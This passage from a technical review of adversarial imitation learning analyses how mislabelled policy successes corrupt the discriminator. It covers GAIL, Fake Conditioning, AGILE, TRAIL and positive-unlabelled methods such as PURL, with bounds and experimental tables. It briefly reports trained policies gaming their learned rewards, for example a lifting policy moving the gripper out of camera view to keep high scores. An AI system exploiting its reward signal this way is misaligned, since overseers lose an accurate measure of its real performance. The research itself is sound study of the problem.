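If κ equals α, the clean risk drops out of the identity and every discriminator has the same contaminated risk, K/2. If κ is larger, the factor α − κ is negative, so the discriminator that minimises the contaminated risk maximises the clean risk and scores bad samples above good ones. This is the general form of the reversal in the two-outcome example. The reversal cannot happen with pure demonstrations, because α is then 1 and κ cannot exceed 1.

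A reversal would not show up in the training curves. Suppose that good and bad samples are perfectly distinguishable and that α = 0.8. The best possible discriminator then agrees with 60% of the labels, counting both pools equally, at both κ = 0.6 and κ = 1. At κ = 0.6 it classifies every sample's quality correctly, but at κ = 1 it classifies every good sample as bad.

Blanchard and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in general terms. Unless one assumes that κ is below α, any pair of sources that fits the data still fits it after the labels "good" and "bad" are swapped. A developer who suspects a reversal needs outside evidence, such as a few samples of known quality.

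Low discriminator accuracy is not a sign of collapse either. In *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026) calculated that replacing a share ν of the labels with random ones, while keeping the original proportion of positives, raises the best achievable balanced error from t to (1 − ν)t + ν/2. The contaminated-risk identity gives the same formula with ν = 1 − α + κ. At α = 1 and κ = 0.9, a perfect judge of quality would have a balanced error of 45% on the training labels, and a developer who looked only at that number might conclude that it had learned almost nothing.

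When κ is below α, one can sometimes recover both numbers from the data. Blanchard and colleagues show that this works if neither source contains a share of the other. The smallest ratio of the policy's density to the demonstrations' density is then κ/α, and the smallest value of the inverse ratio gives the second equation.

Labels on single steps usually break this condition, because failed episodes contain many expert-like steps. The method then treats those steps as contamination and returns the highest noise level compatible with the data. That level is arguably the right κ for a reward on single steps, but it is a different quantity from the share of successful episodes. Either estimate goes out of date as soon as the policy changes. Methods that treat the policy's samples as unlabelled need such an estimate, so they have the same problem.

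### How many samples a high κ costs

The identity compares ideal discriminators with unlimited data. With finite data, the small factor α − κ does harm, because it shrinks the useful signal and leaves the sampling error as large as before. Charoenphakdee and colleagues proved a bound on how far a discriminator trained with a symmetric loss falls short of the best one in its class, measured by the ranking risk (1 − AUC when the loss is zero-one). With high probability,

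shortfall ≤ 1/(α − κ) × [K√(2 log(1/δ) × (1/n₊ + 1/n₋)) + 4C]

Here n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of demonstrations and policy samples, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and C measures how flexible the discriminator is. For many standard models, C shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, as the other term does. To keep the bound constant as κ rises, both pools must then grow in proportion to 1/(α − κ)². With pure demonstrations, κ = 0.5 requires 4 times as many samples as κ = 0, κ = 0.9 requires 100 times as many, and κ = 0.99 requires 10,000 times as many. If the demonstrations are slightly impure, with α = 0.95, then κ = 0.9 requires 400 times as many samples as pure demonstrations do at κ = 0.

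These multiples come from an upper bound, so a real discriminator may need far fewer samples. The theorem concerns ranking, but the same division by α − κ applies to the balanced risk because the identity has the same form.

A more serious difficulty for imitation is that n₊ is usually fixed, because new demonstrations require an expert, whereas a simulator can supply any number of policy samples. With 1,000 demonstrations, unlimited policy samples, K = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.08 at κ = 0 and 0.77 at κ = 0.9, even without the flexibility term. Random ranking has a risk of 0.5, so the theorem does not guarantee better-than-random ranking at κ = 0.9. The growing rejection of held-out demonstrations in Xu and Denil's robot-arm experiment is consistent with this, but their check does not isolate the cause, since longer training on a fixed set of demonstrations could produce overfitting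 at any κ.

A little contamination might help early in training. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Binary classification with corrupted labels*, studied cases in which the usual fitting procedure behaves badly, for example because the two classes are perfectly separable. A logistic classifier can then keep lowering its loss indefinitely by making its scores more extreme. A few wrong labels prevent this and so act as regularisation. They help only when they are a small fraction of the sample, and the helpful number grows as the square root of the sample size. For 10,000 samples that suggests about 100 wrong labels, which a policy that succeeds even 5% of the time would exceed.

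### Keeping the factor positive

A developer cannot hold κ down without holding the policy back, but can dilute it. Tangkaratt and colleagues build the negative pool from two parts, a share λ of non-expert samples and a share 1 − λ of the policy's own samples. Good samples then make up only κ(1 − λ) of the negatives, and the contaminated-risk identity becomes

contaminated risk = (α − κ(1 − λ)) × R + K(1 − α + κ(1 − λ))/2

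This is their Lemma 1. They recommend λ = 0.5 because it keeps the contamination of the negatives at or below 0.5, even when κ reaches its maximum of 1. Since they assume α is above 0.5, the factor stays positive throughout training. A larger λ would also work, but it would give more weight to the non-expert samples, whose labels are less reliable for reasons described below.

Because the sign is guaranteed, the best policy against the ideal discriminator is provably the expert's, even though some demonstrations are bad.

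Dilution also reduces the number of samples needed. At α = 1 and κ = 0.9, setting λ = 0.5 raises the factor from 0.1 to 0.55 and lowers the sample multiple from 100 to about 3.3. Dilution helps less when the demonstrations are poor. At α = 0.6 and κ = 1, the factor is positive but only 0.1.

The lemma assumes a supply of pure non-expert samples, which are unavailable in this setting. RIL-Co, the algorithm from Tangkaratt and colleagues, approximates them with demonstrations that a classifier scores as bad. The guarantee weakens if some of those are good. If a share ε of them are good, the contamination of the negatives at λ = 0.5 is (ε + κ)/2, and for κ = 1 this stays below α only if ε is less than 2α − 1. When the demonstrations are 90% pure, ε can be anything below 0.8, but when they are 60% pure, more than four in five of the samples scored as bad must really be bad.

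### Noise that changes with time

The theorems so far treat each round of training separately, with its own fixed κ. *Learning from Time Series under Temporal Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Gerych and colleagues, 2024) instead models an error rate that depends on the time step. It studies sequences in which every time step has a label, such as a patient's daily self-reports. One of its examples is self-reported alcohol consumption, whose accuracy varies with the season.

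Their noise model is a table of flip probabilities, Q(t), for each time t. If the table is known, one can pass the classifier's predicted probabilities through Q(t) before comparing them with the noisy labels, and the classifier that minimises this corrected loss would also fit the clean labels best. In practice the table is unknown, so their method estimates it together with the classifier. In their experiments, methods that assumed a constant error rate did worse.

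Time here means position in a sequence, not stage of training. One could reinterpret t as the training round, with a separate table for each round, but three of the paper's assumptions would then be problematic. First, the method uses complete sequences to fit a classifier, whereas a reward model must score current samples before later values of κ are known. Second, the paper assumes that label errors do not depend on a sample's features once its true label is known, which again requires the policy's successes to look like the expert's. Third, it assumes that most labels of each class are correct at every time. With pure demonstrations and equal pools, this holds at every κ below 1, but with ten policy samples per demonstration it fails once κ passes 0.1.

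### Noise that the learner causes

In all of this work, the error rate changes for reasons unrelated to the classifier. In adversarial imitation, however, the discriminator helps raise κ by training the policy. Two neighbouring research areas deal with parts of this feedback loop.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues warn that accuracy can fall sharply when the class prior, the proportion of good samples, shifts between training and use. They recommend the balanced error or the AUC when the proportion may change. That advice carries over to a reward model scoring an improving policy, but it addresses a difference between two given proportions and does not cover a proportion that moves in response to the classifier's own scores.

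The other area, performative prediction, studies models whose use changes the data they later meet, as when a traffic forecast alters which roads drivers take. A central question is whether repeated retraining settles at a stable point. For a reward model, stability alone would not be reassuring, because a discriminator that outputs 1/2 everywhere is stable when paired with a policy that matches mediocre demonstrations.

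As a toy model of the loop, suppose that the policy improves at a rate proportional to α − κ, because the learned reward carries less signal as the gap closes. Then κ approaches α exponentially but never crosses it, so in this model the feedback slows learning but the reward never reverses. Each halving of the gap takes the same training time and quadruples the number of samples needed for the same error bound.

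The calculation doesn't account for the policy also training on the discriminator's mistakes. The error bounds are averages over fixed distributions of good and bad samples. A discriminator with an AUC of 0.99 still misranks one pair in a hundred, and reinforcement learning can move the policy towards the bad samples that score too high. The distribution of bad samples then shifts to where the discriminator is weakest, and the bound for the old distribution no longer applies.

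## Adversarial imitation: experiments on mislabelled successes

If the noisy-label theory is right, mislabelled successes should do little damage when demonstrations are plentiful and much more when they are scarce. Żołna and colleagues ran their BabyAI experiments with three amounts of demonstration data, so their results offer a check on this prediction, although they set out to answer the simpler question of whether mislabelled successes do any harm at all.

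### Deleting the successes

A BabyAI agent reads an instruction and sees the 7 × 7 cells in front of it. In GoToLocal, it must go to a named object. In PickupLoc, the instruction may also describe the object by its position relative to the agent's starting point, and in PutNextLocal the agent must put one named object next to another. The discriminator reads the instruction and the whole episode. The agent receives its only reward at the end, when it performs a "done" action.

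The diagnostic test, called Oracle Filtering, uses the true reward to find the agent's successful episodes and delete them from the negatives. The agent never receives the true reward. For each task, the full set of demonstrations is the smallest with which behavioural cloning (supervised learning of the expert's actions) succeeds more than 99% of the time. This set has 125,000 demonstrations for GoToLocal, 250,000 for PutNextLocal and 354,000 for PickupLoc. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs. Its last column shows results for a remedy described below.

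| Task | Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | Oracle Filtering | Fake Conditioning with Done Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoToLocal | 1/64 | 67.3 | 52.3 | 99.5 | 98.9 |
| | 1/8 | 90.8 | 86.6 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| | Full | 99.9 | 98.7 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| PickupLoc | 1/64 | 65.2 | 60.4 | 98.2 | 96.5 |
| | 1/8 | 95.9 | 90.4 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| | Full | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| PutNextLocal | 1/64 | 26.8 | 26.9 | 66.7 | 98.2 |
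| | 1/8 | 77.9 | 80.8 | 93.1 | 99.6 |
| | Full | 99.9 | 94.9 | 97.4 | 99.3 |

With about 2,000 demonstrations of GoToLocal, deleting the mislabelled successes nearly doubled the success rate. Deleting them also helped on a task where the instruction never changes and the target is always the red ball, raising the success rate from 78.5% to 99.7% with the smallest set of demonstrations.

Żołna and colleagues conclude that filtering solves every level with one eighth of the demonstrations that behavioural cloning needs, which they describe as an order of magnitude fewer. But by their own 99% criterion, the filtered agent never solves PutNextLocal.

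### Is it the wrong labels?

Besides removing wrong labels, the filter gives the discriminator information about the true reward, because every negative it keeps is a verified failure. The agent never receives this reward. The filter also increases the number of failures in a batch. At κ = 0.9, about 10 of every 100 GAIL negatives are failures, whereas all 100 filtered negatives are, so the discriminator gets about ten times as many examples of what to avoid. A cleaner test would fix the number of failures in each batch and vary only the number of mislabelled successes.

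The pattern across dataset sizes is also hard to explain by contamination alone. With the full GoToLocal set, GAIL's agent ends up succeeding 98.7% of the time, so nearly all of its fresh negatives are mislabelled, yet filtering adds only 1 point. With the smallest set, only about half of the fresh negatives are mislabelled at the end, and filtering adds 47 points.

Part of this is a ceiling effect, since no agent can exceed 100%. Comparing failure rates avoids the ceiling. On GoToLocal, GAIL fails about 95 times as often as the filtered agent with the smallest set, 27 times with the middle one and 4 times with the full one. PutNextLocal is an exception, with a ratio between 2 and 3 at every size.

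Contamination and overfitting most likely act together. As κ rises, memorising the demonstrations lowers the discriminator's loss more, and a small set is easy to memorise. With 125,000 demonstrations, memorising is much harder, and the discriminator apparently keeps ranking successes above failures, as the theory predicts for an ideal discriminator.

### Fake Conditioning

Fake Conditioning, the remedy proposed by Żołna and colleagues, needs no true reward. It replaces an episode's instruction with a different one chosen at random. An episode in which the agent walks to the yellow key is almost certainly a failure at "go to the green ball", so it is a safe negative however good the agent has become. The negatives come from the agent's episodes in the Agent version and from demonstrations in the Expert version, with the instructions swapped in both. The agent always acts on the original instruction.

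This creates two new weaknesses. The discriminator never sees the agent's episodes with their real instructions, so the agent may find and exploit its errors. If a swapped instruction names an object that is not in the room, the discriminator can recognise the negative from the first frame and learn nothing about behaviour.

A second discriminator, the Done Detector, addresses these problems. It is trained with complete demonstrations as positives and the same demonstrations cut short as negatives, so it has to learn whether the agent has carried out the instruction. The agent's reward is the average of the two discriminators' rewards. The researchers also tried Blank Conditioning, an extra discriminator that compares the agent's episodes with the expert's while the instruction is hidden, but this brings the false negatives back.

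| Training method, 1/64 of the demonstrations | GoToLocal | PickupLoc | PutNextLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 52.3 | 60.4 | 26.9 |
| Agent Fake Conditioning | 90.3 | 89.5 | 91.4 |
| Agent version with Done Detector | 98.9 | 96.5 | 98.2 |
| Agent version with Blank Conditioning | 64.2 | 85.3 | 59.4 |
| Expert Fake Conditioning | 89.0 | 72.5 | 91.0 |
| Expert version with Done Detector | 99.4 | 93.1 | 96.9 |

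The Blank Conditioning row is arguably better evidence than Oracle Filtering that mislabelled successes do harm, because it reintroduces them without using the true reward. Success falls by 26 points on GoToLocal and 32 on PutNextLocal. With eight times as many demonstrations, the loss is less than half a point on all three tasks, which again suggests that mislabelled successes do harm only when demonstrations are scarce. The comparison is imperfect because a discriminator without access to the instruction would weaken the reward even if the labels were correct.

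On PutNextLocal with the smallest set, Fake Conditioning reaches 98.2% and Oracle Filtering 66.7%. The filtered discriminator had no false negatives, so something else must have limited its performance. Perhaps failed episodes look clumsy whatever the instruction, so the discriminator can separate them from demonstrations without learning what "next to" means. Fake Conditioning uses competent episodes as negatives, and their only flaw is that they don't match the instruction. If this explanation is right, some of Fake Conditioning's advantage over GAIL also comes from better negatives rather than fewer wrong labels.

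The Expert version failed differently. Without the Done Detector, it succeeded 53.1% of the time when given the full set of PutNextLocal demonstrations, compared with 94.9% for GAIL, even though almost every label was correct. Żołna and colleagues suspect that the agent exploited a discriminator that had never been trained on an agent's episodes. Adding the Done Detector raised the success rate to 99.6%.

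The agent's ability to end its own episodes mattered more than the labels. Without it, the full remedy's success rate with an eighth of the demonstrations fell from 99.7% to 63.8% on GoToLocal and from 99.6% to 15.9% on PutNextLocal. By comparison, Oracle Filtering had raised success by 12 or 13 points on those tasks at that dataset size.

### Two earlier heuristics

Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues encountered the same problem with AGILE, a method related to GAIL, in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018). Their agent moves blocks around a 5 × 5 grid to satisfy instructions such as putting a red circle above a blue square. The discriminator gives each state a score, D, and the agent receives a reward whenever D exceeds 0.5. Before each update, AGILE ranks a batch of the policy's states by D and discards the highest-scoring ones as probable false negatives.

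The best setting kept only the lowest-scoring 25%. With larger shares, the agent learned faster at first, but after 100 to 200 million steps its success rate began to fall, and the reward model's accuracy fell too. At 25%, training stayed stable and the success rate reached 99.5%.

Discarding three quarters of the negatives is less extreme than it sounds, because each episode lasted 30 steps. An agent that reaches the goal on the eighth step and stays there spends about three quarters of the episode in goal states. The reward threshold adds to the risk. In the two-outcome example, D for a success is 1/(1 + κ), which is 0.57 at κ = 0.77, so a small error in D can remove the reward.

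Bahdanau and colleagues also found it crucial to regularise the discriminator by capping the size of its weights. They describe the cap as a general part of their training set-up, so it apparently did not prevent the deterioration when AGILE discarded too little. This is some of the best evidence that false negatives matter even with a regularised discriminator. The heuristic's weakness is that it relies on the discriminator's own scores. A policy would exploit a bad state that scores too high, but AGILE discards such states along with the real successes. Bahdanau and colleagues warn that keeping too small a share may deprive the reward model of its most informative negatives, but when the share was too large, the reward model produced a growing number of false positives.

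Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, tried to prevent successes from entering the data. Their simulated robot arms learn from camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. "Actor early stopping" restarts an episode once the discriminator's score has stayed above the episode's median for ten consecutive steps, so the negatives contain few successful frames. GAIL with early stopping matched human performance at lifting a cube, putting it in a box and stacking it. A version that used the true reward to decide when to stop did even better, but it leaks information in the same way as Oracle Filtering.

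### Overfitting to irrelevant features

Early stopping was not enough when two irrelevant blocks lay on the table. The agent earned about 30 points out of 200 for lifting the cube, because the discriminator had memorised where the blocks started in all 100 demonstrations. As a control, Żołna, Reed and colleagues started the agent's training episodes from those same positions, and the agent did much better. The control removed the irrelevant cue but kept the labelling rule, so it is a cleaner test of overfitting than Oracle Filtering is of contamination.

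The full method, TRAIL, adds a constraint based on the first ten frames of expert and agent episodes, when neither has done anything useful yet. It reverses the discriminator's loss on those frames whenever the discriminator tells the two sources apart at least as well as chance. This makes the discriminator unlearn features that were visible before the task began. TRAIL earned about 180 points with the extra blocks present. It also scored 25 held-out demonstrations similarly to the ones it had trained on, whereas GAIL with early stopping scored the held-out ones below 0.5. TRAIL includes early stopping, so these results do not show that the constraint would be enough by itself.

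Overfitting and contamination are only partly rival explanations. Żołna, Reed and colleagues argue that the agent's own improvement pushes the discriminator towards irrelevant features, which would make contamination the cause of the overfitting. The two explanations can be distinguished at the start of training, when κ is close to zero and there are hardly any successes to mislabel. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025), a survey, describes discriminators that become overconfident especially at that stage.

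Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *PDM*, attribute this early failure in legged robots partly to the positives. Human motion data mapped onto a robot's body can contain feet that slide or sink into the ground. The robot cannot reproduce these errors under the simulator's physics, so the discriminator can use them to tell the two sources apart however well the robot moves. They therefore train a second policy to track the human motion in the simulator and use its rollouts as the positives. The discriminator's scores for the two sources then converged without early saturation, although every sample from the main policy was still labelled negative.

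*Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) describes another experiment, which holds κ fixed by pausing the policy's updates while the discriminator keeps training, and reports unstable rewards. The policy could not improve during the pause, so a rising share of false negatives cannot have caused the instability.

A discriminator can also fail by learning too little. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on the table-top game Klask, GAIL trained smoothly but the agent played badly. The discriminator's accuracy was 55–60% and its loss was about 0.68, close to the 0.69 that guessing would give, as would be expected if the policy matched the expert. In fact, the discriminator had learned little more than that experts stay close to the ball, partly because it saw one frame at a time. Many single frames from good and bad play probably look alike, so step-level contamination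 may have contributed.

### Regularising the discriminator without changing the labels

If overfitting causes most of the damage, limiting the discriminator should help even when every policy sample is still labelled negative. *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck* (Peng, Kanazawa et al., 2018) tested this on a simulated humanoid that learned each skill from a single recorded motion. Its method, VAIL, passes the discriminator's input through a noisy encoder and caps how much information gets through, so that the discriminator cannot perfectly separate the recorded motion from the policy's samples. The paper compared VAIL with a gradient penalty, which discourages scores that change sharply with small changes in the input. The table gives the average joint-angle error in radians.

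| Method | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spin kick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| GAIL with gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| VAIL | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| VAIL with gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Hand-designed reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

VAIL cut GAIL's error by half or more on every skill except running, without correcting any labels. Contamination may still have been harmful, because a cap on information also limits how far the discriminator can exploit irrelevant features once contamination makes them useful.

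The largest study, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained over 500,000 agents on ten control tasks with 11 demonstrations each. On the four easiest tasks, agents did very well without an explicit regulariser or a correction for false negatives. A policy close to expert level implies a κ close to 1, so contamination alone did not prevent success on these tasks.

Two features of these tasks made it easier to learn despite mislabelled successes. The experts were also trained by reinforcement learning, so the agent's successes probably looked like theirs. On three of the four tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls. Because the GAIL reward is always positive, the robot would learn to stay upright even if the reward were the same for its behaviour and the expert's.

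Regularisation mattered more on the harder tasks. Spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer of the network can amplify changes in its input, worked best overall, with dropout and weight decay only slightly behind. But on the two tasks with human demonstrations, a loss that treats the policy's samples as unlabelled did better. Drawing negatives from as large a store of past experience as possible also helped. Such a store contains many early failures, so this may have worked partly by diluting the false negatives, although the study did not test that explanation.

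More recent work supports the same conclusion. In *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026), adding a regulariser to an existing method's discriminator raised scores by 3 to 6 points on four control tasks. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that the error shrinks as 1/N for N demonstrations if large rewards are penalised and the policy is kept close to a reference. Comparable error bounds for general adversarial imitation shrink as 1/√N, so halving them takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. The 1/N bound does not get worse as more of the policy's samples become good. However, it applies to the gap to the expert on a regularised objective and does not show whether the final reward model can still distinguish good samples from bad ones.

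Regularisation can also reduce performance. Chirra and colleagues ran GAIL on three small video games using regulariser settings from the earlier large study. GAIL did best with no regulariser, scoring 0.85 on a scale where the expert scores 1. Its score fell to 0.76 with weight decay, 0.73 with a gradient penalty and 0.32 with spectral normalisation.

### How the score becomes a reward

The main subject of Chirra and colleagues is the formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward. They had a language model propose and combine formulas, trained a policy with each of 200 candidates on a version of Space Invaders, and favoured those that brought the policy closest to the expert. If x is the logarithm of the density ratio between expert and policy, the winning formula is

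reward = 0.5 × σ(x) × (tanh(x) + 1)

On Space Invaders, the formula found by the search brought the policy 20% closer to the expert than GAIL's formula and raised returns by 12.5%. It also did well on games and simulated robots that were not used in the search. It beat GAIL in three of the five regularisation settings, but not when the discriminator had no regulariser.

The new formula differs from GAIL's mainly in how much it rewards bad behaviour. Most of the samples the policies visited had x between −1 and 0, and Chirra and colleagues associate values near −2 with almost random play. GAIL's formula gives a reward of 0.69 at x = 0 and 0.13 at x = −2, so near-random behaviour still gets 18% of the reward for expert-like behaviour. The new formula gives 0.25 and 0.002, which reduces that share to less than 1%.

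It offers little protection against false negatives. In the two-outcome example with pure demonstrations, a failure earns 0 and a success earns 1/((1 + κ)(1 + κ²)), which falls from 0.95 at κ = 0.05 to 0.27 at κ = 0.95. The gap between the two rewards therefore shrinks by 72%, compared with 76% for GAIL's formula.

Chirra and colleagues use a fixed formula and suggest that one that changes during training might work better. In the two-outcome example, multiplying the reward by (1 + κ)(1 + κ²) would keep the reward for success at 1, but an algorithm would first have to estimate κ.

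## Treating policy samples as unlabelled instead of negative

Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning builds a guess at κ into the discriminator's loss. It trains a classifier from known positives and a mixture of unknown composition. Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre (2025), in *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data*, give the example of medical records, where patients with a diagnosis are known positives and those without one may be healthy or undiagnosed. In adversarial imitation, the demonstrations are the known positives and the policy's samples are the mixture. No sample has a negative label, so the method must estimate the loss on bad samples indirectly.

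### Recovering the loss on bad samples

Suppose that a share η of the policy's samples are good and look like the demonstrations. This assumed class prior stands in for the contamination rate κ, which nobody knows. Three averages are easy to compute:

- P⁺, the loss on the demonstrations when they have positive labels
- P⁻, the loss on the same demonstrations when they have negative labels
- U, the loss on the policy's samples when they have negative labels

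Let B be the average loss on bad samples with negative labels. The policy's data are a mixture, so

U = ηP⁻ + (1 − η)B, and therefore (1 − η)B = U − ηP⁻

The subtraction removes the good samples' share and leaves the loss on failures, although nobody has identified a single failure. Adding the loss on good samples gives the PU risk:

PU risk = ηP⁺ + U − ηP⁻

GAIL's discriminator minimises P⁺ + U instead. With the logistic loss, GAIL's ideal discriminator scores a sample D = p/(p + q), where p and q are the sample's densities under the demonstrations and the policy. The ideal PU discriminator scores it ηp/q, capped at 1. Both scores rise with p/q, so they rank samples in the same order, apart from ties at the top. With unlimited data, PU learning therefore changes the size of the rewards but cannot improve the ranking. Any improvement must come from how the two losses behave on limited data.

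### Why the estimate falls below zero

The true value of (1 − η)B cannot be negative, because it is an average loss, but its estimate can. If a discriminator has memorised its data and gives a raw score of 5 to every demonstration and −5 to every policy sample, U is 0.007 and P⁻ is 5.007. At η = 0.5, the estimate is then about −2.5. With scores of 10 and −10, it would be about −5. GAIL's loss cannot fall below zero, but the PU risk keeps falling as the memorised scores become more extreme.

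Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, demonstrated the problem on handwritten digits. They trained a neural network to recognise even digits from 100 labelled positives and 59,900 unlabelled examples. The training risk fell below zero, and the test risk ended up higher than that of a network trained on the same 100 positives and 50 true negatives.

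Their remedy is to stop the estimate at zero:

non-negative PU risk = ηP⁺ + max(0, U − ηP⁻)

In practice, the algorithm checks U − ηP⁻ on each small batch of data. If the value falls below a tolerance of −β, the algorithm takes a step to raise it by increasing the scores of the unlabelled samples and lowering those of the positives. On the digits, this method gave the lowest final test risk of the three. Newer work such as *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) still starts from this estimator.

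The clip has a simple meaning in adversarial imitation. For a policy sample with a negative label, the logistic loss is −log(1 − D), which is also the usual GAIL reward. U is therefore the policy's average reward, and P⁻ is the average reward that the demonstrations would earn. Keeping U − ηP⁻ at or above zero means that

policy's average reward ≥ η × demonstrations' average reward

At η = 0.5, the discriminator must give the policy at least half the expert's reward. This rules out the extreme collapse in which every policy sample earns almost nothing, but it does not ensure that the reward goes to the right samples.

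### PURL

Xu and Denil applied the non-negative estimator to reward learning in a method called PURL. Their discriminator takes states as input but not actions. Each update draws demonstrations and past policy experience from the replay buffer, takes a clipped PU step, and then trains the policy on −log(1 − D). The method requires no other changes to the GAIL loop.

They tested PURL on a simulated two-legged walker and on two robot-arm tasks with camera images, lifting a banana-shaped object and stacking one cube on another. A trained policy supplied 50 demonstrations for walking and lifting and 200 for stacking. The main GAIL baseline used the same heavy image augmentation as PURL, such as flipping and random cropping, which made it a stronger baseline than the original GAIL.

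On the walker, every method came close to the expert. On lifting, GAIL without augmentation overfitted from the start, while PURL came close to the expert and learned much faster than augmented GAIL. On stacking, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after about 10 million steps. PURL reached a much higher peak but did not master the task.

The most direct evidence about the discriminator comes from the held-out lifting demonstrations. GAIL's discriminator increasingly rejected them, while PURL's kept accepting all of them. Both discriminators rejected held-out failures. So PURL's discriminator had learned something about lifting that carried over to new expert episodes, at least on this task.

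In another lifting test, the irrelevant objects on the table were cubes in the demonstrations and longer blocks in the policy's environment. PURL again beat GAIL. The subtraction cannot explain this result, because it relies on the policy's successes looking like the demonstrations, and here the shape of the objects distinguished the two in every image. The clip is a better explanation, since it limits how much a discriminator can gain by using that difference.

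Xu and Denil also used PU learning to guard against errors in a reward model trained on human ratings or other annotations. They treated the annotated states as positives and the policy's states as unlabelled, trained a discriminator to estimate where the reward model can be trusted, and set the reward to zero everywhere else. Without the discriminator, the lifting policy learned to move the gripper out of the camera's view, where the reward model still gave high scores after the arm had dropped the object. With it, the policy did about as well as one trained on the true reward. The discriminator only determines where the reward is set to zero, so it does not need to distinguish a good lift from a mediocre one.

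The paper's 2019 preprint claimed that treating policy samples as unlabelled "largely eliminates" GAIL's overfitting, but the 2020 version acknowledges that some overfitting remains and that performance on the arm tasks tends to level off and eventually decline. Xu and Denil suspect that the constantly changing data are responsible, because the guarantees of Kiryo and colleagues assume a fixed dataset and a correct class prior. Xu and Denil also kept η constant, although the share it represents rises as the policy improves.

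The tests in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* are less favourable to the PU loss. Like a discriminator with no regulariser, it worked best with a discriminator learning rate of 10⁻⁶, at least a hundred times lower than the best rate for the policy. The study's explanation is that very slow learning can itself act as regularisation, which suggests that the PU loss did not provide enough on its own. The clip helped on the locomotion tasks, but the version without it did much better on the robot-hand tasks.

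It is also unclear whether the PU loss's advantage on the two tasks with human demonstrations came from correcting false negatives. The human demonstrators could end an episode when they liked, but the policy could not, and some of the hammering demonstrations probably failed. The policy may therefore have been unable to match the demonstrations exactly, regardless of the labels.

### What a fixed η does

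Out of every 100 policy samples, 100κ are good, and the PU risk subtracts 100η of them. The share of good samples left among the implied negatives is

(κ − η)/(1 − η)

| True share κ | η = 0.2 | η = 0.5 | η = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.13 | −0.80 | −2.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.13 | −0.40 | −1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.00 | −0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

At η = 0.5, the correction is exact only when half of the policy's samples are good. When κ reaches 0.9, four in five of the implied negatives are good samples, compared with nine in ten for GAIL. A fixed η therefore helps least late in training, when mislabelled successes are most common.

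The rewards in the two-outcome example show the same thing. With pure demonstrations and κ above η, an ideal PU discriminator gives a success the reward log(κ/(κ − η)). At η = 0.5 and κ = 0.6, this is 1.79, compared with 0.98 for GAIL. With η unchanged, the two rewards are 0.81 and 0.75 at κ = 0.9, and both are 0.69 at κ = 1.

Early in training, the subtraction removes more good samples than the policy has produced. The negative shares in the table are impossible as proportions, and the clip applies in this range. At κ = 0.1 and η = 0.5, the policy must still earn at least half the expert's average reward. If its few successes earn as much as the demonstrations, its failures must earn at least about 44% as much on average. The policy can still learn, because successes earn more than twice as much as failures. This limit was probably looser in Xu and Denil's runs, since the algorithm allows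 a tolerance of β and held-out failures scored near zero throughout.

Tests on fixed datasets provide little evidence about errors of this size. Kiryo and colleagues tested their method with class priors from 20% too low to 20% too high. On the digits, larger errors did more harm, and guessing too low was worse than guessing too high. On three other datasets, a guess 10% too high did at least as well as the true value, perhaps because a higher prior makes the clip act more often. In imitation, η = 0.5 is five times the true value at κ = 0.1 and 44% below it at κ = 0.9.

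Even so, 0.5 was the best value when Xu and Denil varied η on the lifting task. The discriminator classified every trajectory as a failure when η was low, including the held-out expert ones, and as a success when η was high. The low-η result is partly due to the cut-off of D = 0.5 between success and failure. An ideal PU discriminator gives a success the score η/κ, so at κ = 0.8 and η = 0.3 it would score even an expert episode at 0.38 while still ranking it above every failure. The policy's performance, which is better evidence than these classifications, also peaked at η = 0.5.

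The replay buffer may explain why a constant worked as well as it did. In the earlier example of a buffer that keeps everything, only about 45% of the stored samples are good when κ reaches 0.9, and that share is close to the best η. However, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* found that 0.7 worked well on most tasks, and Xu and Denil expect the best value to vary with the task and the number of demonstrations.

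### Do the predicted successes confirm η?

Xu and Denil also report that as the lifting policy improved, the discriminator classified more of the policy's states as successes, and that at convergence the predicted success rate matched η. They describe this as correct behaviour, but the match is not useful evidence for PURL, because the discriminator could not have settled at any other rate.

If the predicted rate is the discriminator's average output, an ideal PU discriminator cannot track a true success rate κ above η. Its output is ηp/q wherever that ratio is below 1. Averaging over the policy's samples means multiplying by q and summing over all samples, so q cancels and the average is η times the total probability under p, which is η regardless of κ. When κ is below η, however, a discriminator that scores every success at 1 and every failure at 0 has an average output of κ. As κ rises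 during training, the average therefore rises with it to η and then stays there, whether κ stops at 0.5 or continues to 0.95.

The rise is some evidence that the discriminator recognised the policy's successes, but the plateau mostly reflects the estimator. The scores on expert episodes are more informative. If 90% of the samples in the buffer had been good, an ideal discriminator would have scored expert states at only 0.56, but PURL's discriminator accepted them all with apparent confidence. This could be because about half the samples in the buffer were good, or because the discriminator still recognised the expert by its style.

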